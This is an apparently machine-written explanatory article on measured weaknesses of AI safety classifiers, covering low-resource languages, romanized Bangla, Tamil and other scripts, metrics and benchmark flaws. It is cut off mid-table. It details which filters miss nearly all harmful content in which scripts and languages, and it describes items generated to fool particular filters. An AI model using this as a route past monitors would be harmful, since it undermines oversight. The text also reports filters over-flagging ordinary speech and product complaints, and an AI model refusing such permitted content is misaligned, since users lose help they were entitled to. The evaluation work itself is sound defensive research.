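# Where AI safety classifiers are weaker: languages, images, speech, technical subjects, long inputs and agent tools

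## How safety classifiers work and how a gap is measured

A safety classifier is a model, separate from an AI assistant, that labels text, images or audio as allowed or not allowed. Companies run them alongside their chat assistants to block requests for seriously harmful help and to stop a harmful answer before the user has received all of it. Many current classifiers are guard models, which are language models that a developer has fine-tuned or instructed to return a verdict instead of holding a conversation. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *PolyGuard* that safety research has concentrated on English. A classifier that works well on typed English questions may do worse on Tamil, a chemical formula or a voice recording. A coverage gap is a measured difference in a classifier's errors between one language, form, subject or channel and another. A channel is any route by which content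 enters or leaves the system, such as typed text, an image, speech, an attached file or a tool result.

### Where the classifiers sit

The simplest arrangement uses an input classifier to check the user's message and an output classifier to check the assistant's reply, often while the assistant is still generating it, so that the system can cut the reply short. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude assistants, used this arrangement in an earlier version of its defences against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain that this arrangement was weak because the output classifier received only the reply, and some replies look harmless without the user's question. They replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the growing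 reply together with the prompt.

That cost about 50% more to run. A later version therefore screens all traffic with a first stage that needs little computation and sends only the suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the total, to a more accurate second stage. In the production system, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers the assistant has already computed while generating its reply. The probe is therefore not entirely separate from the assistant, but it is trained separately and produces its own classification.

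Assistants are also trained to refuse some requests on their own. A refusal is text that the assistant generates, whereas a classifier's flag comes from another model and takes effect regardless of what the assistant would have written. Either can occur without the other, so evaluators need to record them separately. Kumar and colleagues separately label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the assistant refused. A dangerous question that the assistant declines is a harmful prompt with a harmless response.

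Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of a pool of 10,000 harmless messages. Every monitor caught the harmful requests that the assistant refused more often than the ones it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Because the monitor and the assistant's own refusals tend to fail on the same requests, one cannot multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

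### From a score to a decision

A typical classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks the content. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless material. The natural default of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that a threshold near 0.1 gave the best balance of errors for two widely used guard models.

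Operators of large services usually start by deciding how many harmless conversations they are willing to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Thresholds this strict require finely graded scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict. The guard's scores were exactly zero or one in 99.8% of cases, and when false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

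The trouble with other languages is that the scores shift. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran an open toxicity classifier on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, for instance sentences that quote a hateful remark in order to reject it. Its typical score on them was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. At the default threshold of 0.5 it blocked 42% of these harmless sentences in French and 58% in Portuguese, while it missed 54% of veiled hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. So one setting left French speakers less protected and Portuguese speakers more censored. Moving the threshold would only have traded one failure for the other, because the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones little better than chance in both languages. (All three authors hold positions at Tuteliq, a company that develops harm-detection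 systems, or advise it, and they disclose the interest. They ran public models on public test sets.)

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer to a question, on tasks that included content safety. For each model, they chose the confidence threshold at which 95% of accepted answers were right in English. At the same threshold, only 90% were right in Tamil, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. Across 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average, but the models' confidence fell by only 1.8. On the safety tasks, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that, for one decision model, a 95% guarantee calibrated on US English held in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

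Setting a separate threshold for each language helps, but it requires labelled examples, and low-resource languages by definition have little text or labelled data for training. Du and colleagues recovered an average accuracy of 93.7% with 50 examples per language and 94.9% with 500. However, the models could answer fewer questions with enough confidence, 60% in Tamil compared with 85% in English. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports a weaker result for small samples, with thresholds fitted on 83 examples per language exceeding the permitted error rate in 47% of trials on average. Much of this evidence comes from tasks such as sorting voice-assistant commands, so the exact figures may not apply to guard models.

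### The error rates

Every test of a classifier comes down to four counts. Call an unsafe item *caught* if the classifier flags it and *missed* if it passes. Call a harmless item a *false alarm* if the classifier flags it and *cleared* if it passes. Then:

- miss rate = missed / (caught + missed)
- recall = caught / (caught + missed) = 1 − miss rate
- false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + cleared)
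- precision = caught / (caught + false alarms)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports recall, the false-alarm rate and F1. This is a sensible minimum, because either error rate alone can mislead. Sabadin and colleagues tested a simple list of offensive words among their systems. On Hindi written in Latin letters, the list had a false-alarm rate of zero but also missed all of the veiled hate, because its Hindi entries were all in Devanagari script and nothing matched.

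F1 combines precision and recall in one number, but it also depends on the share of test items that are unsafe. A classifier that misses 5% of unsafe items and flags 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95 on a test that is half unsafe. If only one item in a hundred is unsafe, the same classifier flags about five harmless items for every unsafe one it catches, and its F1 drops to 0.28. On a mostly unsafe test, even a rule that flags everything can get a high F1. F1 scores from benchmarks with different proportions of unsafe items are therefore not comparable.

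Averaging obscures even more. In this invented example, a classifier is tested on 2,000 messages, 1,800 in English and 200 in a low-resource language.

| | Unsafe items caught | Harmless items flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 855 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| Low-resource language | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 60% | 5% | 0.55 |
| All together | 895 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | 10.5% | 5% | 0.92 |

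The F1 of 0.92 in the bottom row looks fine, so a buyer who saw only that row would not guess that the classifier lets through most unsafe messages in the second language. An average that gives each language equal weight can also hide a weak language. If nine languages score 0.95 and one scores 0.55, the average is 0.91.

A ranking of languages can show large gaps that are only sampling noise. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with an identical true error rate of 10% and 100 test items each, and the best and worst still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. They estimate that an 80% chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse requires about 200 items per language, and that a 5-point shortfall requires about 800. These counts apply separately to unsafe and harmless items.

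Attack success rate measures something else, the whole system:

- attack success rate = harmful requests that end in a harmful answer / harmful requests sent

Suppose an input classifier misses 40% of harmful requests, the assistant gives a harmful answer to 10% of those that get through, and the output classifier misses half of these answers. The attack success rate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2%. The rate is low, although neither classifier is strong, mainly because the assistant itself refuses most of the harmful requests that reach it. With a more compliant assistant and the same classifiers, the rate would be higher.

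Even for an assistant with no classifier around it, the rate mixes several causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with a model borrowed from educational testing, in which assistants are the pupils and harmful prompts the exam questions:

P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the assistant's general robustness, and δ adjusts it for the language. The opposing terms are β, how hard the prompt is to refuse in English; γ, the general difficulty of the language; and τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer assistants from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. The equation was fitted to 1.9 million responses in ten languages. Contrary to the usual expectation, 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable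 in English than in low-resource languages. An attack success rate, high or low, is therefore weak evidence about a classifier's coverage gap.

### Paired tests and what distorts them

If a classifier scores 90 on an English benchmark and 80 on a Thai one, the Thai questions may just be harder. A paired test rules this out by presenting the same items in several forms. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) built an unusually strict paired test for guards that approve or block each action of an AI agent. They translated only the user's instruction in 1,220 labelled steps, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the proposed action, the history and the correct label unchanged, byte for byte.

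They also tested a placebo version with trivial spacing changes, because some guards change their verdicts even after edits that don't affect meaning. One guard gave a different verdict on 12.1% of steps when the instruction was in Swahili, 10.5 percentage points more than under the placebo. Six English rewordings changed every guard's verdicts less than translation did, which suggests the effect comes from language rather than phrasing. The direction of the change varied. With Amharic instructions, one guard blocked 5 points more of the harmless steps, and another missed 7.4 points more of the attacks.

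Most paired tests translate the harmful content itself, which introduces errors. A garbled request is not a fair test, and Zhang and colleagues traced some of their most extreme results to severe mistranslations, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences overall. Fluent machine translation can also distort results by making the test too easy. Du and colleagues gave models the same items in a human translation and in one by a language model, and the models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 comparisons. On a Tamil reading test, the shortfall against English was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. For their general test items, Tasawong and colleagues started from machine translation and had fluent speakers edit the text until it read naturally, which is slower but probably worth it.

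Labels carried over from English are a second source of error. Benchmark builders commonly copy the label "unsafe" from the English original to each translation, as Kumar and colleagues did for 16 languages. Kumar and colleagues then had people check 50 items per language, and the majority labels for originals and translations agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). Individual annotators agreed with one another much less, at 0.46. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes an automatic check that translates the text back into English and compares the safety labels. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language model used as a judge labeled 6.7% of the prompts it had rated harmful in English as harmless after translation. Some of these changes are surely the judge's own errors, as the paper acknowledges.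 But if all of those translations really were harmless, a flawless classifier scored against the copied English labels would appear to miss 6.7% of unsafe items.

The third distortion affects tests of the whole system. An assistant that does not understand a request may give a useless reply, which an evaluator then counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in Grok, the only model family in their set where they suspected it, and found that the model had not understood the request in 2.2% of cases. Correcting for this changed the attack success rate by less than one point. The result is reassuring for large commercial models in the languages tested, but it is little evidence about small models.

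### The channels

Most of these measurements compare languages, but paired tests and separate error rates work just as well for other kinds of input. A classifier trained mainly on short English text could fail on each kind described below for a different reason.

- Low-resource languages: the classifier has met few examples of harmful or ordinary speech in them.
- Romanization (writing a language in Latin letters when its usual script is different) and code-mixing (using words from two or more languages in one sentence): familiar words turn up in spellings and combinations that were rare in training.
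- Local harms: translated English data contains few of the taboos, slurs and rumours of another country.
- Chemical notation and code: a string of symbols can carry the meaning of a sentence without any of its words.
- Biology: ordinary coursework shares its vocabulary with dual-use content, meaning knowledge that serves legitimate research and could also help someone cause harm.
- Images: a text classifier cannot process pixels, and a picture and its caption may each be harmless until someone puts them together.
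- Speech: a transcript drops tone of voice and adds recognition errors.
- Long documents and attachments: one harmful passage may be a tiny share of the text, or lie beyond the context window (the longest input, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once), and a system that reads in smaller windows can split it.
- Tool results, function calls and structured outputs: the content is machine-formatted data, and whether an action is harmful often depends on the task the user set.

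## One set of prompts in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

Many Singaporeans speak Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a southern Chinese language. For *RabakBench*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,341 short Singlish texts, translated each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and ran 13 moderation systems on all four versions. The researchers work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Each translation keeps the label of its Singlish original, so the test compares each system's performance on the same content in four languages.

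### Building the benchmark

The team started with Singlish comments from online forums, some harmful and some harmless. Forum comments are often fragments, so the researchers used templates to turn them into messages that someone might send to an assistant. They then added harder items. One language model wrote texts meant to make a moderation classifier miss harmful content or flag harmless content, a second model judged whether the classifier had erred, and a human reviewer discarded texts that made no sense or did not fit Singapore. The team mainly targeted LionGuard, GovTech's classifier for Singaporean content, but also tested against OpenAI Moderation, Amazon's AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Meta's Llama Guard 3.

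The second stage was to label each text under any of six headings (hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct) or none. Labelling everything by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers looked for language models to replace human labellers. Six people fluent in Singlish and six candidate models labelled the same 50 examples. For each person in turn, the researchers checked how often a model agreed with the other five people at least as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, and their majority vote decided every label in the full set. Their agreement with human labels was 0.68 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for judgements on which people also differ, though the researchers chose the models using only 50 examples.

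Translation was the hardest stage, because standard translation models tend to tone down offensive language or misread slang. Speakers of each language chose the best translations of 20 Singlish sentences over three rounds, and wrote their own when no machine translation was good enough. The researchers gave these examples to GPT-4o mini, the best of four models they compared, and had it translate the rest. Human raters then scored 200 of the machine translations from 1 to 5. Malay averaged 4.09 and Chinese 3.83, close to the scores for the human-approved examples. Tamil averaged 2.49, and even the human-approved Tamil examples scored only 3.30. There were only two Tamil raters, and they may have been strict. But Singlish slang uses Hokkien and Malay words that have no Tamil equivalent, so some of the Tamil items are probably less offensive than the originals but still labelled "unsafe".

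### The scores

Chua and colleagues counted a text as flagged if a system put it in any category that corresponds to one of theirs. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for eight of the systems.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
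| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |

The paper gives Llama Guard 3 an average of 51.4, which does not match the system's four scores. Of the other five systems, Google Cloud Model Armor averaged 69.5, Azure AI Content Safety 66.2, the smallest PolyGuard model 51.6, OpenAI Moderation 51.1 and Google's ShieldGemma 31.7.

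WildGuard, an open guard model, declines the most across the four languages. It is among the best systems in Singlish, still decent in Chinese and weak in Malay, and it detects almost nothing in Tamil. AWS Bedrock Guardrails' scores fall to nearly zero in Chinese and Tamil, which don't use the Latin alphabet. OpenAI Moderation also seems to fail in Tamil, since its F1 on insults is 56.4 in Chinese and 2.5 in Tamil. Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, varies by only about five points across the languages.

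A buyer could have predicted several of these failures from the languages each classifier supported or was trained on. Amazon's documentation in early 2025 listed English, French and Spanish for Bedrock's content filters. Perspective API, Google's older toxicity scorer, officially covered Chinese but not Malay or Tamil, and its scores match that coverage. WildGuard's training data is mostly English, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and their own PolyGuard covers Chinese but not Malay or Tamil. The small PolyGuard model scored 75.7 in Chinese, and its overall average implies a mean of about 44 across Singlish, Malay and Tamil. Alibaba advertised 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3Guard. But official language lists are only a rough guide. Meta named eight languages for Llama Guard 3, none of them Chinese, Malay or Tamil, yet the model was hardly worse in Chinese and Malay than in Singlish.

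The paper's margins of error are too small. It gives AWS Bedrock's Singlish score as 66.42 to 66.58, but with 1,341 items, chance alone moves a score near 66 by two to three points either way. The printed range is about as wide as one would expect for the average of a thousand resampled scores, rather than for a single score. The 0.6-point gap between Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard from OpenAI, is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. WildGuard's drop in Tamil is far too large to be chance.

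### A filter that flags everything

About 76.6% of the items are unsafe. A "filter" that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.766, so:

F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) ≈ 0.867

A filter that blocks everything would score an F1 of 86.7 on the table's scale. That is higher than the average of any of the 13 systems, so choosing by F1 alone would favor that filter over all of them. Even gpt-oss-safeguard's score in Chinese, 86.6, is slightly lower.

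The problem also arises in less extreme cases. Flagging one more text raises F1 whenever the chance that the text is unsafe exceeds half the current F1. A system with an F1 of 80 can therefore raise its score by flagging anything that is more than 40% likely to be unsafe, and on this test a text picked at random is 77% likely to be. The benchmark thus favors systems that flag readily, and a cautious filter that caught 70% of the unsafe texts with no false alarms would score only 82.

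The scores still contain usable information about misses. If F is the F1 score as a fraction, f the false-alarm rate, and 0.305 the ratio of harmless to unsafe items, then:

recall = F × (1 + 0.305 f) / (2 − F)

The paper reports no false-alarm rates, but f has to lie between 0 and 1, which sets limits on the miss rate.

| System and language | F1 | Miss rate with no false alarms | Miss rate if it flagged every harmless text |
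|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock, Chinese | 0.6 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| WildGuard, Tamil | 2.3 | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Tamil | 46.8 | 69% | 60% |
| AWS Bedrock, Singlish | 66.5 | 50% | 35% |
| WildGuard, Singlish | 78.9 | 35% | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard, Tamil | 83.3 | 29% | 7% |

The lowest-scoring systems missed nearly all the unsafe texts, whatever their false-alarm rates. WildGuard caught between 12 and 16 of roughly 1,027 in Tamil, and AWS Bedrock caught three or four in Chinese. Near the top of the ranking, the false-alarm rate matters much more. An F1 of 83 could belong to a filter that misses 29% of harm but raises no false alarms, or to one that misses 7% and blocks every harmless message. The low scores are therefore strong evidence of gaps in language coverage, but a buyer can learn very little from the order of the leading systems.

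Poor translation cannot explain the sharp drop in Tamil scores either. gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 64.6 on insults in Tamil, against 68.0 in Singlish, so most of the insults evidently survived translation. Its F1 on suicidal thoughts fell much further, from 71.5 in Singlish to 42.8 in Tamil, and poor translation may be part of the reason.

Llama Guard 4 scores best in Tamil, even though it trails in Chinese. The formula implies that it caught at least 58% of unsafe texts in Tamil and at most 57% in Singlish. But it was much worse at naming the right category in Tamil. Its F1 for suicidal thoughts fell from 54.9 in Singlish to 19.4 in Tamil, and for violence from 25.7 to 4.4. The most likely explanation is that the model flags more Tamil text in general without interpreting it more accurately, which this test rewards. Qwen3Guard shows a milder version of this pattern. Its overall score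 is higher in Tamil than in Singlish, yet its F1 falls from 55.0 to 38.2 for suicidal thoughts and from 36.1 to 25.0 for discriminatory remarks. Some of its consistency across languages may come from extra flagging, but we can't tell how much without false-alarm rates.

*SEA-Guard* (2026), which introduces guard models for Southeast Asian languages, reports the missing false-alarm rates for each language. It tests systems on assistants' replies from SEA-SafeguardBench, the benchmark by Tasawong and colleagues. Google's Model Armor had almost the same F1 in English (47.8) and Tamil (46.5), but its false-alarm rate was 8.3% in English and 13.2% in Tamil. The chance that it scored a random unsafe reply above a random harmless one was also lower in Tamil, at 62% compared with 67% in English. The largest SEA-Guard model performed evenly across English, Tamil and Malay, with an F1 of about 80 in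 each, but it flagged 26 to 27% of the harmless replies. At that threshold, it would be unusable for an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand.

RabakBench has about 314 harmless texts per language, which is enough to publish the same figures. By Sabadin and colleagues' estimate, that many texts would reliably reveal a ten-point difference between languages but not a five-point one. The rates would also look worse than in daily use, since some of the harmless texts were included because a filter had flagged them as suspicious.

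### Exaggeration, swearing and what counts as unsafe

False alarms matter a good deal in Singlish because its speakers often complain in dramatic terms. Chua and colleagues give the example of a speaker who threatens to "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro). They write that people who know Singlish hear ordinary frustration, but most of the filters flag a serious risk of self-harm. If filters routinely make this mistake, Singlish speakers will learn to write to assistants in standard English, which the researchers rightly count as a harm.

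The benchmark is poorly suited to measuring this, though, because the instructions for the three labelling models give nearly the same phrase, in a sentence about failing exams again, as an example of suicidal thoughts. A labelling model that followed its instructions would mark such a text unsafe, and a filter that flagged it would then be scored as correct. Either label is defensible, since a joke about suicide is sometimes serious, but the paper treats this kind of phrase as safe in its argument and unsafe in its instructions.

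The definition of "unsafe" is also broad elsewhere. The same instructions class a vulgar complaint about a long queue as socially unacceptable misconduct, and the benchmark's definitions put a remark about how condoms work under sexual content unsuitable for minors. The operators of a government website for families might well want to block both remarks, but those of a general assistant for adults would not. A filter built for such an assistant loses points here for allowing them, as its makers intended. The broad definition probably also helps explain why three quarters of the items are labelled unsafe.

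The 13 systems use different categories from the benchmark's, so the researchers matched them by hand. Llama Guard 3's closest category to insults was "defamation", which is much narrower, and its F1 on insults was 1.3 in Singlish and Tamil and 0.0 in Chinese and Malay. These near-zero scores in all four languages reflect a difference of policy, because Meta did not build the model to block rudeness. On suicidal thoughts, where the definitions are close, Llama Guard 3 scored 68.6 in Singlish, 66.6 in Chinese, 64.1 in Malay and 34.7 in Tamil, which looks like a real gap in Tamil. On hate, AWS Bedrock scored 71.2 in Singlish, 32.9 in Malay and 1.0 in Tamil. These comparisons within one category are more reliable than the overall averages, because only the language changes.

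The way the systems were matched to the benchmark also favoured the two leaders. gpt-oss-safeguard takes its rules as written text, and the researchers gave it the benchmark's own definitions, while most other systems used their makers' policies. Qwen3Guard sorts content into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the researchers counted "controversial" as a flag, which can only have helped on a test that rewards frequent flagging. For systems that return a probability, they set the threshold at 0.5, although Tasawong and colleagues found that two guard models did better with a much lower one. These choices are fair to a customer who would use the products as they come, but they make the averages a poor measure of what each model can do.

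### Items selected to fool particular filters

The team targeted four of the 13 systems (OpenAI Moderation, AWS Bedrock, Azure and Llama Guard 3) when it generated its harder items. A text included in a benchmark because a filter misclassified it will lower that filter's score. The other nine systems were tested on the same texts without being targeted, although any that share a target's weaknesses would also score lower.

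The effect does not seem to be the main cause of the ranking. AWS Bedrock was a target and scored 66.5 in Singlish, well above DuoGuard and Llama Guard 4, which were not targets. The attacking model wrote in Singlish, so any misses it found lowered a target's Singlish score in particular, and the true fall from Singlish to Chinese or Tamil may be larger than the table shows. The selection does make the absolute numbers hard to use. AWS Bedrock's 35 to 50% miss rate in Singlish does not measure the share of harmful messages it would let through in everyday use in Singapore.

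GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, a public scoreboard, tests chat assistants on 50 RabakBench prompts in four Singaporean settings and reports an average refusal rate of 88%. This rate does not measure how well safety filters perform.

### PolyGuard's benchmark in 17 languages

Chua and colleagues contrast WildGuard's average of 47.3 on RabakBench with the 86.1 that its developers reported on English tests. The difference means little because the tests vary in their questions, languages and shares of unsafe items. PolyGuardPrompts, a test set built by Kumar and colleagues, allows a cleaner comparison for other languages. It has 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages, for a total of about 29,000 items. The items are translated from an English safety test, so they contain none of the local slang that makes RabakBench distinctive, and the languages do not include Malay or Tamil.

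*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on another guard model, breaks down the scores for users' prompts by language. These are again F1 scores, and Qwen3Guard is in its strict setting, which counts a "controversial" rating as a flag.

| System | English | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 88.8 | 81.0 | 72.2 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.8 | 67.9 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
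| Llama Guard 4 12B | 74.4 | 62.5 | 59.9 | 58.2 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 89.3 | 86.2 | 84.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |

WildGuard again ranks near the top in English and at the bottom in a language with a different script, this time Arabic, while Qwen3Guard again scores nearly the same across languages. Because the two benchmarks have different items and authors, this agreement is good support for both findings. The results differ for Llama Guard 4, which beats Llama Guard 3 by about 12 points on RabakBench but trails it in every column here. That fits the suspicion that indiscriminate flagging greatly raised its Tamil score.

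Faulty labels are unlikely to explain WildGuard's drop in Arabic. In the label check by Kumar and colleagues, agreement between originals and translations was 0.96 for Arabic, slightly above the average. Agreement for Japanese was 0.76, the lowest of the 16 translated languages, so faulty labels may explain some of the Japanese shortfall.

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists classifiers' scores on assistants' replies by language, and they show the same weakness. WildGuard scores 74.5 in English but 44.4 in Arabic, and Llama Guard 4 scores 66.4 in English but 46.8 in Arabic. The larger PolyGuard model, which was trained on all 17 languages, scores between 70 and 78 in the nine languages listed separately.

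An F1 score of 75 on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts is a better result than a 75 on RabakBench. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a small guard model for assistants' replies, only 16.6% of the PolyGuardPrompts replies are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every reply would get an F1 of 28, compared with 87 on RabakBench. False alarms lowered the multilingual HaloGuard's score more than misses did. It made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses, although it wrongly flagged only about 6% of the harmless replies.

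The column "Eight others" averages Hindi and Thai with six European languages, which obscures how much lower those two score. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports its model's lowest scores in Hindi and Thai, 64.2 and 73.9, against an average of 83.1 for all 17 languages. In Hindi the model missed 22.2% of the harmful replies, compared with 4.6% in English. Bad translation is an unlikely cause, because the people who checked Kumar and colleagues' samples gave Hindi the highest translation rating of all 16 languages. The model's developers had generated training data from the failures they saw on this benchmark, so the model would probably do worse on a new test.

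## Bangla in native script, Latin letters and mixed language

AWS Bedrock scored higher on the Malay version of the Singaporean test than on the Chinese or Tamil versions, but these differ in language as well as script, so the scores don't isolate the effect of Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) varies the written form within one language, Bangla, which has about 250 million speakers. Its 10,245 prompts appear in Bangla script, in Latin letters, and code-mixed with another language. Most of the classifiers tested missed more unsafe prompts in Latin letters than in Bangla script, and two guard models missed about twice as many.

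Many people in South Asia type in Latin letters every day. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu messages were romanized.

### Making the three versions

The prompts come from five safety datasets and a collection of product reviews. Fixed rules convert each source's categories into four labels: safe, offensive, harmful and severe. "Offensive" means an insult or a prejudiced remark without a request for harmful help. All versions of a prompt share one label and stay in the same part of the data, so no classifier trains on another version of a test prompt. The test set has 2,049 prompts, 698 labeled safe and 1,351 with one of the other labels. Of the safe prompts, 576 are negative product reviews that the researchers reworded as customer-service requests.

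For the romanized version, the researchers had a language model change only the script. For the code-mixed version, they machine-translated each prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%), matched the translated words to the Bangla ones, and replaced about 40% of the Bangla words with their translations. This method ignores grammar, so it produced some sentences that no speaker would write. Nobody checked either version by hand.

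The swapped words keep their own script, so a code-mixed prompt is still mostly in Bangla letters, which is a poor match for ordinary chat. Native speakers rated machine-written mixed text for *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026), and the Hindi raters noted that people who mix Hindi and English informally mostly use Latin letters for both. BanglaShield has no version that is both romanized and mixed, although many Bangla speakers probably write that way.

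### Miss rates and false alarms

Kabir and colleagues tested three guard models and six general language models instructed to act as classifiers. One guard, PolyGuard, covers 17 languages but not Bangla. Another is IndicGuard, which Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (*IndicGuard*, 2026) trained on Bangla, nine other Indic languages and English. In the table, a miss is any offensive, harmful or severe prompt that a system labels safe. All figures are percentages.

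| System | Misses, Bangla script | Misses, code-mixed | Misses, romanized | False alarms, Bangla script | False alarms, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
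| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Mean of these six | 47.0 | 49.1 | 63.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 19.8 |

A miss rate of 47% is high even for Bangla script, but it depends a good deal on the labels. The six language models received only the names of the four labels, without definitions. The rules also count as unsafe some prompts that an assistant should answer. Kabir and colleagues expect a helpful reply to prompts labeled "offensive", and they label everything in one source's "mental health" category as harmful. The differences in miss rate between versions are more reliable, because a doubtful label is equally doubtful in all three.

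Romanization raised the six models' average miss rate by 16 points. Cohere's Command A+ accounts for a good part of that increase, since it classified 92% of all romanized prompts as safe. The other five models' average rose from 46.6% to 58.6%. Gemma 4 performed about the same on romanized Bangla as on Bangla script. It may have helped that the model that produced the romanized text was also built on Gemma, although IndicGuard is built on Gemma too and got much worse.

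PolyGuard missed about 442 of the 1,351 unsafe prompts when they were in Bangla script and 816 when they were in Latin letters. The increase is just as large among the severe prompts, which ask for high-risk help, so debatable labels cannot explain it. On those prompts, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 16% to 45% and IndicGuard's from 16% to 52%. IndicGuard also raised fewer false alarms on prompts in Latin letters, so it was flagging fewer prompts overall, both safe and unsafe. PolyGuard raised more false alarms as well as missing more unsafe prompts.

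On romanized prompts, Llama Guard 3's false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, or about 138 of the 698 harmless prompts. All but 122 of the harmless prompts were reworded reviews, so at least 16 of those it flagged were ordinary complaints about a product. Its miss rate on severe prompts stayed at about 37%. Despite its apparent improvement, the model flagged more romanized text in general and became worse at distinguishing unsafe prompts from harmless ones, as Llama Guard 4 probably did in Tamil.

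Code-mixing had a much smaller effect, which varied little between inserted English, Hindi and Urdu words. When the six language models answered the prompts as assistants, they gave harmful help about as often for romanized prompts as for prompts in Bangla script (34.0% and 35.8%), partly because two of the models often failed to understand the romanized ones.

### Training data, tokenizers and spelling

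Training data is the best-supported cause. Kabir and colleagues trained the same small classifier four times, once on each version alone and once on all three together. The table gives its F1 scores, averaged over the four labels.

| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
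| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
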